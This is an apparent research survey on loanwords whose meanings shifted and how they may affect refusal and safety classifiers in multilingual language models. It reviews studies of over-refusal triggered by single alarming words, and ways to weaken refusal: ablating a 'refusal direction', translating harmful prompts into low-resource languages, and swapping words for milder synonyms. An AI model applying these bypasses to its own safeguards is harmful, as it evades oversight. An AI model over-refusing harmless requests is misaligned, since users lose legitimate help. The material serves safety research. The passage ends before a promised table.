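# Borrowed words with shifted meanings and the safety behaviour of multilingual language models

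## How borrowed words change meaning and how safety systems read them

A loanword is a word that speakers take from one language, the donor, into another, the recipient, and use as an ordinary word. Quechua speakers took *plata*, "money", from Spanish, and English speakers took *kosher* from Yiddish. *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?* (2025), a test of language models in ten languages, notes that every language has some loanwords. A word's meaning often changes during or after borrowing. In German, a *Shooting* is a photo shoot, and in the Philippines, to *salvage* a suspect is to kill that person without trial.

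Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, and many also add a separate system that screens what users write and what the model answers. People write to these systems in many languages and mix them freely, so the input routinely includes borrowed words. In *Observatorio Lázaro*, Elena Álvarez-Mellado (2026) found that unadapted English loans make up about two in every thousand words in the Spanish press, based on 993 million words of news. When a borrowed word's meaning has shifted, a screening system could flag harmless text or miss harmful text, and the model could be less likely to refuse a harmful request.

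### Kinds of borrowing

Martin Haspelmath, in *Lexical borrowing*, distinguishes material borrowing, in which speakers copy a sound together with its meaning, from structural borrowing, in which they copy only a pattern. Loanwords are the main kind of material borrowing. Russian *buterbrod*, "sandwich", comes from German *Butterbrot*, a compound of the German words for butter and bread. Russian speakers can't divide the word into those parts, because *buter* does not mean butter in Russian and *brod* does not mean bread.

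In a loan translation, or calque, speakers translate a foreign word piece by piece into their own language. Haspelmath's *Loanword typology* gives the example of Spanish *rascacielos*, from English *skyscraper*. In a semantic loan, an existing word takes on a new meaning from a foreign one. German *kontrollieren* used to mean only "check", but under English influence it now also means "have control over". A search for English spellings would find neither word.

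A pseudo-anglicism, by contrast, looks English, but English speakers do not use it, or not in that sense. Spanish *footing* means jogging, and *balconing* means jumping off a hotel balcony, usually towards the pool. Álvarez-Mellado (2020), in *An Annotated Corpus of Emerging Anglicisms in Spanish Newspaper Headlines*, counted such words as anglicisms when labelling 21,570 headlines. Haspelmath would not call them loanwords if Spanish speakers put them together themselves. On that stricter definition, a word built within a language is a local creation even if all its parts were borrowed, so English *train station*, made of two borrowed roots, is not a loanword either. Historians of a language need this distinction, but a safety system probably has less use for it because the spelling looks English in both cases.

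False friends are words that look or sound alike in two languages but mean different things. Some are loanwords whose meanings changed after they were borrowed, but others are not loanwords at all. German *Gift*, which means "poison", and English *gift* both come from an old Germanic root for giving, and the German word changed meaning independently. If a system read *Gift* in a German sentence as a present, that would be evidence of trouble with lookalike spellings in general, but it would not show that borrowing plays any special part.

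Finally, a transliterated loan uses a different script from the donor language. Russian митинг (*miting*), from English *meeting*, means a political rally. A reader who knows both alphabets can recognize the English word, but a program that compares letters finds no match.

### How meanings shift

Speakers often borrow a word for only one of its uses. German *Angst* covers fear of any sort, but English speakers took the word from psychology and use it for a neurotic kind of anxiety. A borrowed word can also gain a wider meaning. Russian *piar*, from the abbreviation *PR*, now covers all kinds of promotion and hype. Other borrowed words come to mean a different thing. Japanese *baikingu*, from *Viking*, means a buffet, because the Imperial Hotel opened Japan's first buffet restaurant in 1958 and called it "Viking".

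Changes in offensiveness matter more for safety. German *Shitstorm* is the best-studied case of a borrowed word that became less offensive. A group of German linguists chose it as Anglicism of the Year for 2011, and Duden, the standard German dictionary, defines it as a "storm of anger and outrage on social media", in DW's translation. Prisca Augustyn compared German and English news texts to trace the word's history and explain why Germans do not perceive it as vulgar. It appears in all registers of German. A filter that works from a list of English obscenities would still flag a sober German newspaper report that used the word, because it contains an English swear word.

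Researchers have tried to measure how far loanwords move. The *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) describes how Takamura, Nagata and Kawasaki did it in 2017 for Japanese words from English. They started from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words according to the company they keep in text. They projected the Japanese embeddings into the space of the English ones, so that the two sets became comparable, and then took the cosine similarity of each loanword *j* and its English source *e*:

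cos(*j*, *e*) = (*j* · *e*) / (‖*j*‖ ‖*e*‖)

A value near 1 means that the two words occur in similar contexts. A low value suggests that the meaning has changed, though Takamura and colleagues recognised that it could also mean that Japanese speakers had adopted only one of the English word's senses. The measure is also limited for safety purposes because it doesn't show how the meaning changed. A loanword that kept one harmless sense out of five could score as low as one that became a word for killing.

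### Loanword or code-mixing?

Bilingual speakers also use words from one language in sentences of another, even when the wider community hasn't adopted those words. Linguists call this code-switching or code-mixing, and a single-word switch can look exactly like a loanword. Haspelmath discusses an Australian German sentence, *Wir müssen sie reporten zur Polizei*, "We must report them to the police". *Reporten* is a loanword if it belongs to the speaker's stored German vocabulary, and a switch if the speaker took it from English on the spot.

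Linguists can't observe what a speaker is thinking, so they use outward signs to judge whether a word is a loanword. Haspelmath considers the most reliable sign to be whether people who speak only the recipient language use the word. That test fails where the whole community is bilingual, so linguists go by frequency instead and count a foreign word as a loan if speakers regularly use it to express a concept. Adaptation to local sounds and grammar is a third sign, but a weak one, because a word like *reporten* has a German ending whether or not it is a loanword.

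Theorists also disagree, with some treating borrowing and switching as a continuum. Poplack and Dion hold that the two are distinct and that a word is integrated abruptly, but even they call telling them apart "the thorniest issue in the field of contact linguistics today" (quoted in Álvarez-Mellado). Álvarez-Mellado follows Poplack and Dion for practical reasons. In the Spanish project, a switch is a fluent stretch of several words that a bilingual produces, and a loan is a word that people use without knowing the donor language.

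A prompt in mixed Hindi and English differs from a plain Hindi prompt in many words at once, and perhaps in grammar and script too. If a model refuses the plain prompt but answers the mixed one, researchers cannot attribute the difference to any one borrowed word.

Programs also have trouble identifying borrowed words. English and Spanish share spellings such as *come* (Spanish for "eats") and *pie* ("foot"), although the *pie* in *pie de limón* is the English dessert. Attempts to find English loans in Spanish text by plain dictionary lookup reached F1 scores of only 0.47 and 0.26, according to Álvarez-Mellado. (F1 combines the share of a program's hits that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.) The trained detector behind the newer Spanish database scored 0.86 on annotated text held back from training. *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?* found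 that general-purpose language models consistently fail at the related task of telling borrowed words from native ones, even when the prompt asks them to do so.

A model might handle German *Shooting* correctly even if it fails to identify the word as English, just as most English speakers use *window* correctly without knowing that it came from Old Norse. This failure is therefore limited evidence about whether models know the local meanings, which separate tests measure.

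### Harm in the donor language, harm in the recipient language

For safety, the two most important facts about a borrowed word are whether it has a harmful sense in the donor language and whether it has one in the recipient language. A harmful sense names something a safety policy covers, such as violence, abuse or crime. A word with a harmful sense can still appear in an innocent sentence, as in a news report or a warning.

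| | Harmless sense in the recipient language | Harmful sense in the recipient language |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful sense in the donor language** | German *Shooting*, a photo session; Korean-derived *fighting!*, a cheer | Philippine *estafa*, fraud, from Spanish |
| **Harmless sense in the donor language** | Philippine *gimmick*, a night out with friends; Russian *buterbrod*, a sandwich | Philippine *salvage*, summary killing; South Asian *eve-teasing*, sexual harassment |

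Langenscheidt translates the German noun *Shooting* as "shoot", and the online dictionary LEO translates it as "photo shoot" and explains it as short for *Fotoshooting*. For English *shooting*, LEO's German equivalents include words for a gunfight and for killing someone with a gun. German speakers did not invent the photographic sense, which Merriam-Webster lists third for *shooting*, after firing a gun and gun violence. *Shooting* belongs in the top left cell because the violent senses are prominent in English and missing from the German loan.

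*Fighting!* is a purer example of a violent word with a friendly meaning. The word passed from English into Korean and came back with a new use. According to ABC7's *'Korean wave' sweeps Oxford English Dictionary as new words are added*, the dictionary added it with a group of Korean-related words, as an interjection of encouragement or support, much like "go for it!"

In Philippine English, *salvage* means "to apprehend and execute (a suspected criminal) without trial", according to the Oxford English Dictionary definition that Jennifer Szalai quotes in *Non-fiction corner*. The dictionary added the word in June 2015 in a batch of Philippine English, and its consultant editor, Danica Salazar, listed it among "complete changes" of meaning in the Inquirer's *40 Filipino-coined words now in Oxford dictionary* (2015). Szalai traces this sense to Spanish *salvaje*, "wild". If she is right, the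 meaning comes from Spanish and only the spelling comes from the English verb for rescuing, but a system that works on written text still receives the English spelling.

*Eve-teasing* is a playful-sounding euphemism for men's sexual harassment of women in public places, covering anything from lewd comments to assault. According to PeaceWomen, the media and police in India and Bangladesh have used the term for decades. Litro Magazine says the Oxford English Dictionary dates it to the 1960s, but Word Histories' *‘Eve-teasing’* (2022) found it in an Associated Press report from New Delhi of 21 March 1958. *What Is Eve Teasing?* (2017) reports that people in nine villages in Punjab identified it as a significant problem in their community. English outside South Asia has no such compound, so its "donor sense" is only what a reader would guess from "Eve" and "teasing".

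*Eve-teasing* and *salvage* both belong first to local varieties of English, so strictly the donor is English as people use it in Britain or the United States, and the recipient is another English. *Salvage* also appears in Filipino. *Know Your Rights 4* (2016), the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism's Filipino translation of a rights guide by the Free Legal Assistance Group, has the form *isa-salvage*, "will be salvaged", which adds Tagalog grammar to the English verb. By Haspelmath's signs, that looks much more like a loanword than a passing switch.

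In the other two cells, the donor and recipient senses are either both harmful or both harmless. *Estafa* came into Philippine usage from Spanish, as The Daily Tribune's *31 Filipino words to be included in Oxford’s new words list* mentions, and Rappler (2015) glosses the Philippine word as "fraud", its meaning in Spain too. *Gimmick* changed meaning in the Philippines, but both senses are harmless. Words like these are useful as controls. If a safety system made as many errors on *gimmick* as on *salvage*, the shift towards harm could not be the reason.

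### What a safety system does with a word

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. (In counts such as Álvarez-Mellado's, "token" means one occurrence of a word.) Developers usually build the vocabulary from letter sequences that are frequent in a large body of text, so the tokenizer tends to keep common English words whole and split rarer words. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token.

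At that first step, the German *Shooting* and the same capitalised word in an English headline are identical. Lower-case *shooting* may be a different token, but neither token is marked as German or English. The model can only distinguish the two meanings in its later layers, where it combines each token's vector with those of the surrounding tokens. In a sentence about dresses and studio lights, these layers can shift the vector for *Shooting* towards photography, provided that the model has learned from enough German text to make the connection. *Isa-salvage* keeps the English spelling after its prefix, so it may well share tokens with the English verb. Митинг and *meeting* have different tokens, so the model must learn any link between them during training.

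A safety classifier is a separate system that labels text as harmful or harmless. It typically computes an estimate *p* of the probability that the text is harmful, and flags the text if *p* is at or above a threshold *t*. Developers train it on labelled texts. A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model. It can check the user's prompt before the main model answers, or the answer before the user sees it.

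Refusal training changes the weights of the main model. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining such requests, until a refusal becomes the likely response. They usually include harmless requests with helpful answers as well, because otherwise the model could learn to refuse everything. The model need not produce a separate label that an outsider could inspect, so the decision is visible only in what it writes.

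Both systems can make two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless text that the classifier flags, and the equivalent in a model is over-refusal, where it declines a harmless request. A false negative is harmful text that the classifier misses, and the equivalent in a model is a harmful answer to a harmful request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. If developers lower *t*, the classifier catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, so a classifier that misses very little may be flagging nearly everything.

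If a system always reads a borrowed word in its donor sense, it produces false positives and over-refusals in the harmful-to-harmless cell (*Shooting*, *fighting!*). A German who asks what to wear to a *Shooting* next week gets a refusal or a warning about guns. In the harmless-to-harmful cell (*salvage*, *eve-teasing*), the system misses harmful content. It reads a post calling for someone to be *salvaged* as a call for a rescue, and a request for tips on *eve-teasing* as a request for jokes. In the matched cells, the donor reading itself causes no errors.

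A system that recognises the local sense of a word can still mislabel text. The Filipino rights guide uses *salvage* in its harmful sense, but the guide is plainly harmless because it advises people on how to avoid being killed, for example by not leaving the house alone. A system that interpreted the word as "rescue" would allow the guide for the wrong reason, while one that used the Philippine meaning but classified text by that word alone would block it. If developers added *salvage* to a list of violent words, an American asking how to salvage a wet laptop might also be refused. The right label depends on the word's sense, on who is writing and where, and on the rest of the sentence.

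There are two main views of what safety behaviour responds to in real systems. On the first, it responds to word forms, so certain strings of letters trigger a flag or a refusal because they occurred in harmful training examples, whatever they mean in the language being used. On the second, it responds to meaning, which the model represents in a way common to many languages, and it fails where there is little training text in a language. Missing the harmful sense of *salvage* would fit the first view because the word is spelled like a harmless English verb, and the second because the model may have seen too little Philippine text to learn the local meaning. *Shooting* is a more promising test because there is plenty of German text. If a model refused harmless German requests because of that one word, the refusals would be hard to explain on the second view.

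Coverage can also be thin for individual words, even in a widely spoken language like Spanish. In the Spanish database that Álvarez-Mellado describes, 58.7% of the distinct anglicisms occur only once in six years of news. A model could represent Spanish very well as a whole and still have almost no data on a particular borrowing.

No known study has directly tested how safety systems read borrowed words whose meanings have shifted. Such a test would need pairs of prompts that differ only in whether one borrowed word has its meaning from the donor language or from the recipient language. Existing experiments change the whole language of a prompt, mix two languages, or swap several words at once, so they provide only indirect evidence.

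## The view that safety behaviour reacts to word forms

If a model reacts to word forms, we would expect it to sometimes refuse a harmless request because of one alarming word. In English this happens often enough that researchers have built test sets for it. Röttger and colleagues wrote the prompts for an early one, XSTest, by hand, and Cui and colleagues later generated about 80,000 prompts for OR-Bench. *PowerBench* (2026), a newer test of bias in refusals, summarises both as finding that models differ widely in over-refusal and that those that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones.

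In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) also marked the word in each prompt that was likely to cause a refusal. One of their 340 safe prompts asks how to "strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights". Qwen2-VL, a model for text and images, refused 40% of the prompts that, like this one, combine a violent verb with a target that nobody minds harming.

Refusal training is a plausible cause. The harmful requests used in training also contain ordinary wording, and a model can learn to refuse because of that wording alone. To test this idea, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the openly harmful words from training examples and called what was left "refusal triggers". Harmless requests that the models refused were closer to these triggers in the models' internal activations than harmless requests that they answered. On this account, even a word with no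 harmful sense could cause a refusal if it had often appeared next to harmful ones.

### How much one word matters

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured the effect of single words on refusal in eight open models from four families. The study is the strongest evidence for the word-form view, although it is entirely in English.

They began with 321 harmful prompts that one model, Qwen3.5-4B, refused no more than 80% of the time. They inserted an unrelated harm word from a list of 99 into each prompt and changed nothing else. In a separate chat, they asked the model to name the word that did not belong. Even on prompts where the model could identify that word reliably, refusal rose by 33 percentage points when the word was at the end. They then repeated the test in all eight models, using 130 prompts that every model had answered at least some of the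 time. A harm word at the end raised refusal by 10 to 49 percentage points.

An inserted word might change how a model interprets the request, so a second experiment gives better evidence about the effect of word form. The team took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. When they replaced a neutral word instead, refusal changed by 2 points at most.

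The synonym experiment changes a word's form and tries to keep its meaning, which is nearly the reverse of what happens with a shifted loanword. GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in writing the new prompts, judged only 61% of them to be the same request as the original. On that 61%, the swap still lowered the refusal rate by 2 to 16 points. A more lenient judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, accepted 79%, and the drop was again 2 to 16 points on the prompts that both judges accepted. Part of the larger figure may therefore come from changes in meaning, but changing the word alone seems to have an effect.

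### What a harm word does inside the model

To see how a harm word affects a model internally, Zhang and colleagues combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair had a harm word and a neutral word of similar length, such as *bomb* and *garden*. They added every word to the end of every prompt and recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. They took it from a late layer, just before the model starts its answer. For each prompt *p* and word pair *w*, they subtracted the state with the neutral word, *N*, from the state with the harm word, *H*:

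*D*(*p*, *w*) = *H*(*p*, *w*) − *N*(*p*, *w*)

The subtraction removes whatever the two versions have in common, including the effect of adding any word at all. It leaves 96 × 24 = 2,304 differences, and the team split each of them into four parts:

*D*(*p*, *w*) = *μ* + *A*(*p*) + *B*(*w*) + *I*(*p*, *w*)

The shared part, *μ*, is the average of all the differences. *A*(*p*) is the average difference for prompt *p* minus *μ*, and *B*(*w*) is the average difference for word pair *w* minus *μ*. The interaction, *I*(*p*, *w*), is what remains of the difference for that prompt and word pair after subtracting *μ*, *A*(*p*) and *B*(*w*).

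In Qwen3.5-4B, the shared part made up 30% of the total squared size of the differences, the prompt part 32%, the word part 15% and the interaction 23%. The shared part is twice as large as the word part, so different harm words push the model's state in much the same direction. For 21 of the 24 words, the average push had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.96 with *μ*. The other three were *rifle*, *bomb* and *grenade*, which also had the weakest effects on refusal.

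This direction does more than accompany refusals. When the team subtracted one and a half times the average shift from a model's activations, they undid between 41% and 92% of the rise that an inserted word had caused. Adding the same amount to prompts without an inserted word made all eight models refuse more. (Earlier researchers had found a "refusal direction" by comparing whole requests instead of words, and how it behaves across languages is central to the rival view.)

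The same figures are evidence against a crude version of the word-form view, in which every word has a fixed effect. The prompt part and the interaction together account for 55% of the shift, so more than half of it depends on which prompt the word is in.

The team next tested the whole vocabulary of 71,583 words. They added each word to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, and measured how far it moved the model's state along the direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked highest. Words for a style of writing, such as *poetic* and *whimsical*, ranked lowest.

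The ranking also predicted how words affected refusal. When the team added 40 words from across the ranking to new prompts, the rank correlation between a word's position and its effect on refusal was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. Words from the bottom 1% lowered refusal by about 17 points, and words from the top 1% raised it by about 37. In the other seven models, each with its own ranking, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

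However, a word's rank depends heavily on the prompts. *Shoot* was at the 91st percentile on harmless prompts that the model already tended to refuse, but at the 25th on prompts that it almost always answered. *Bomb* dropped from the 97th percentile to the 70th.

### From English words to loanwords

Another result from the scan suggests how these effects might carry over to loanwords. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts a word's effect on the model's state from the word's input embedding alone, the vector the model looks up before processing any context. They tested the formula on words whose stems were not in the fitting data, so that fitting it to *kill* could not help it predict the effect of *killing*. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for a formula that used only a word's length, frequency and number of tokens.

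German *Shooting* and the capitalised English word are identical as tokens, so they share an input embedding. If that embedding largely determines a word's effect on refusal, the loanword might have the same effect in a German sentence as the English word has in an English one. This is an inference, because the study used only English words and prompts. The team leaves open whether a word's effect carries over between languages, and suggests making a separate ranking for each language of a multilingual model.

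There are two reasons to doubt that the English effect would carry over intact. First, training shapes a token's input embedding according to the contexts in which the token occurs, so the embedding reflects how the word is used as well as how it is spelled. If most of those contexts are English, the embedding will mostly reflect English usage, but German text will have had some influence too. Second, in Qwen3.5-4B, the later layers produce most of the push towards refusal after the model has read the word, and the word's own state, taken without context, barely lines up with the direction. The surrounding German words could therefore change how the model interprets *Shooting* before the word affects the decision.

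Experiments with shared vocabularies give the inference some support. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) compared Dutch–English models in which lookalike words either shared one vocabulary entry or had a separate entry for each language. False friends with a shared entry had more similar vectors in the two languages than those with separate entries. The word-form view requires this kind of similarity, but similar vectors do not necessarily lead to similar refusals.

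Shared tokens are useful overall, so developers are unlikely to give them up to protect a few loanwords. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of languages and varied how much vocabulary each pair shared. Models with shared tokens did better on tests of inference and question answering than models with separate vocabularies. Shared tokens of any kind also helped the models represent related meanings in the two languages.

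### Taking the English words away

If English word forms cause refusals, translating a request should remove the cause. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) report a result that fits this prediction in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*. They put the names of social groups into 50 unfinished sentences, such as "[group] tends to …", and machine-translated the resulting 4,900 English prompts into Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts (about 3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones.

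The refusals clustered around particular group names. GPT-5.2 refused 17.8% of the prompts about a "Black person", 11.8% of those about an "Asian person" and 8.9% of those about a "Jewish person". Because the sentences were neutral, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng conclude that the model was probably reacting to English wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused nothing in either language.

A shortage of Swahili training data could explain the result just as well. English makes up about 42.6% of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and Swahili about 0.01%. GPT-5.2 may never have learned to be cautious about race in Swahili, whatever words the user chooses. Native speakers also found mistakes in the translations, including a wrong word for "Sikh". The team's claim that the refusal gap does not depend on translation quality at all seems too strong, because the model has less reason to refuse if a translation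 does not clearly name the group.

The gap between English and Swahili refusals nearly disappears on riskier-looking prompts. For *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), native speakers corrected machine translations of 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. One is a request for a guide to getting an edge in online exams, and its harmful counterpart is about cheating. GPT-5.2 refused 72% of the harmless prompts in English and 68% in Swahili. The team suspects that models give too much weight to words that look unsafe. If so, Swahili words must also be able to trigger refusals, unless the translations kept the English words that trigger them. The model might also be reacting to the topic.

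Other models were less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41% of the harmless prompts in English, 28% in Swahili and 15% in Yoruba. But almost half of its Yoruba answers were off target, compared with 12% in English, so poorer comprehension may explain the lower refusal rate.

Chinese makes a better test than Swahili because models are trained on far more of it, so limited training data is a less convincing explanation for a drop in refusals. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked models to rewrite hate speech in neutral language, a harmless task involving offensive material. GPT-4o mini refused 11.78% of the requests when the hate speech was in English, but only 1.09% when a separate system had first translated it into Chinese. The translation removed the English words but kept the content much the same.

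The team suspects that the models were less able to recognise hate speech in Chinese because safety training centres on English. The translation may also have softened the text. In Spanish, however, Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of requests to rewrite hate speech, a higher rate than any of the nine models reached on the English datasets. The Spanish and English texts came from different sources, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

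The English results of the study also count against the idea that swear words are the main trigger. Only about 20% to 60% of the wrongly refused texts contained one, depending on the dataset, and Im and colleagues conclude that overall toxicity mattered more. Texts about nationality, religion and political ideology were over-represented among the refusals. Together with GPT-5.2's refusals, this suggests that the names of groups may be stronger triggers than swear words.

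Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, extended this kind of testing to seven languages with MORBench, a set of 8,400 harmless prompts that look toxic. These are some of their refusal rates:

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61% | 16% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 33% | 7% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 36% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
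| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 9% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

The Llama 2 figures match what the word-form view would predict for a model that learned its triggers from English examples. But the team generated the prompts separately in each language, so the English ones may look more dangerous. About 90% of Llama 2's training data was English, so thin coverage of other languages could also explain the figures. DeepSeek-R1 14B shows a much smaller difference between languages. A refusal evidently does not need the English word, since both Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-R1 14B refused a French prompt that asked for a network simulation to demonstrate a security product and contained *logiciel malveillant*, the French term for malware.

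In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), four open models refused 83% to 100% of harmful prompts in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali. A gap that large between languages could hide the effect of a single borrowed word. Zhou, Yao and colleagues made a finer comparison in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), translating either a prompt's harmful content or its instruction. GPT-5.4-mini's refusal rate differed by less than 2 points between the two conditions, which is evidence against English harm words being the main cause of refusal in that model.

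### Small models, context and meaning

The models in *Which Words a Model Fears* are small by current standards. The largest has 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the team tested no closed models. If larger models relied less on single words, the results would be weak evidence about the systems that most people use. Within the Qwen family, however, the effect of an inserted harm word was greater in the largest model (49 points) than in the smallest (10 points). GPT-5.2's refusals of neutral sentences also suggest that closed commercial models can overreact to particular words.

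Models' use of context is a more serious problem for the view. The safe prompts that Yuan and colleagues wrote include 25 with homonyms, words that have both an alarming and a harmless sense. A homonym is probably the closest thing in English to a shifted loanword, because only the surrounding text shows which sense the writer intends. DeepSeek-R1 answered all 25. Llama 3.3 fully refused none and partially refused one. Qwen2-VL did worse, fully refusing 12% and partially refusing 8%. The models that understand text better seem to have little trouble with homonyms, at least in English.

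Zhang and colleagues found evidence that even their own models, which react strongly to single words, take some account of how a sentence uses those words. Safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest often share the word *kill*, yet a randomly chosen unsafe prompt would score higher on the direction than a randomly chosen safe one at least 94% of the time.

The insertion experiments also do not establish the word-form view, because *bomb* and *garden* differ in meaning as well as spelling. A model could fully understand both words and still refuse too often because it gives too much weight to any mention of a bomb. In one test, the team added ten of the highest-ranked words to harmless prompts. In 98.6% of the resulting refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it had apparently interpreted the word even though it misjudged the request as a whole.

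Whether a model overreacts to a word's form or to its meaning matters a great deal for loanwords. A model that knew the German meaning of *Shooting* would refuse only if it overreacted to the form or always took the English meaning. The synonym experiment supports a role for form, but a harmless-sounding synonym often has a milder connotation too.

### Predictions for the mismatched words

The view predicts over-refusal for words that are harmful in the donor language but harmless in the recipient language, such as *Shooting*. A model should decline a German request more often when it contains *Shooting* than when it contains a German synonym with no English in it. The vocabulary ranking suggests that the increase would be small for an innocent question about what to wear and larger when the rest of the prompt already looks suspicious. Loanwords from English sexual terms or slurs should cause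 more refusals than loanwords from English weapons terms.

If the word-form view is right, the script should matter as well. *Fighting!* could trigger a safety response in Latin letters, but Koreans usually write the word in their own alphabet, where it shares no tokens with the English word. The Korean spelling should therefore not trigger the same response.

If this view is right, models will miss harm when a word is harmless in the donor language but harmful in the recipient language, as with *salvage* and *eve-teasing*. Zhang and colleagues also tried their synonym swap on harmful prompts, which gives some evidence of how large the effect might be. Replacing the most alarming word with a milder synonym lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points, or by 1 to 11 points on the prompts that GPT-6 Luna accepted as the same request. The models' answers became only slightly more harmful. Models should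 therefore still refuse most requests that use *salvage* for a killing if the rest of the text makes the intention clear. If *salvage* is the only sign of harm, they could miss it altogether.

For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, the team could not find a synonym without a harmful association. Borrowing can supply such a synonym, as *salvage* shows. On this view, the same prediction applies to false friends that were never borrowed, such as German *Gift*, however much German the model was trained on.

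## The view that safety follows meaning shared across languages

A German request for help with building a bomb shares few words with its English translation, yet multilingual models usually refuse both. On this view, both requests lead to much the same internal representation, and failures occur when the training data covers a language poorly. The shifted meaning of a borrowed word is then another fact about a language that a model may or may not have learned.

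Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, describe such a representation in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. They gave the model requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and trained a simple classifier to identify the language from the model's internal state. The classifier's accuracy was 99.6% in layer 1, 40% in layer 11 and 96% in layer 18, the last layer. Random guessing would give 17%. The middle layers evidently carry much less information about the language of the request.

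Those layers also distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and do so similarly in every language. Each harmful request in the test had a harmless counterpart, and Kompella and Mahajan calculated the average difference in the model's state between the two groups. At layer 11, the English difference had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the differences for the Indian languages, which had a similarity of 0.95 with one another. The paired requests were close in topic, so the difference probably reflects harm more than subject matter.

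However, the shared representation may lean towards English. The harm difference was at least one and a half times as large in English as in any Indian language. When the model reasoned about an Indian-language request before answering, 90% to 95% of its notes were in Latin letters. This could matter for borrowed words, because a model that reasons in English about a Filipino prompt must translate *salvage*, and may lose the harmful meaning if it copies the spelling.

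### The refusal direction

Researchers use a "refusal direction" to test whether models refuse in the same way in different languages. They take the model's activations, the numbers it computes at a chosen layer and token position, for a set *H* of harmful requests and a set *S* of harmless ones. The refusal direction *r* is the difference between the two averages:

*r* = (mean of *x*(*t*) for *t* in *H*) − (mean of *x*(*t*) for *t* in *S*)

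Here *x*(*t*) is the activation for request *t*.

To find out whether the direction affects refusal, researchers remove it while the model is running. They scale *r* to length 1, which gives *r̂*, and replace every activation *x* with

*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*

The new activation has no component along the refusal direction and is otherwise the same. If the model now answers harmful requests that it used to refuse, the direction helped produce the refusals. Researchers can also add a multiple of *r̂* to make a model refuse more.

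In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran both tests in 14 languages. They machine-translated English prompts into the other 13 and computed directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts per language. They tested the models on 572 harmful prompts in each language. Before any intervention, Gemma 2 9B answered 0.4% of the harmful prompts in English, 1.4% in German, 3.1% in Chinese and 4.5% in Thai.

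When the team removed any one of the German, Chinese or Thai directions from each of three models, the models answered roughly 90% or more of the harmful prompts in every language they had previously handled safely. Adding the English direction reduced compliance, to 0% in most languages for Gemma. The interchangeability of the German, Chinese and Thai directions is the best evidence for the view, because these languages have different scripts and little vocabulary in common, so shared spellings can hardly explain it.

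The finding is weaker evidence about what causes a refusal. Before computing each direction, the team discarded harmful prompts that the model showed no tendency to refuse. The direction therefore describes a model that is about to refuse, whether because of the meaning of a request or because of one alarming word. If the English spelling of *Shooting* made a model refuse German requests, those refusals could well involve the same direction.

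Wang and colleagues also looked into why translation gets harmful requests past a model if the direction is the same in every language. They used the silhouette score to measure how clearly harmful and harmless prompts separate in the model's activations. For each prompt, *a* is its average distance from the other prompts in its own group and *b* is its average distance from those in the other group:

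silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The average is near 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.24 in Thai. English also scored highest in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, though Gemma's scores varied little across languages. The harmful prompts that models answered lay between the two groups. According to this explanation, a model refuses less outside English because it does not recognise many harmful requests as harmful enough to refuse.

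The silhouette scores do not follow refusal rates closely, though. In Yoruba, Llama scored 0.32, better than in German, but it answered 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The team attributes this to the harmful Yoruba prompts forming a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. If so, a single silhouette score is not a reliable measure of a model's safety in a given language.

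### Languages with little training text

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. The model answered 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

If a model already answers 92% of harmful prompts, removing a direction cannot raise the rate by much. Ivanova corrected for this by dividing the rise in compliance, *c*, by the largest rise possible:

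Δ = (*c*after − *c*before) / (1 − *c*before)

A value of 1 means that the model stopped refusing altogether, 0 means no effect, and a negative value means that it refused more often than before. Ivanova's compliance rates give these values:

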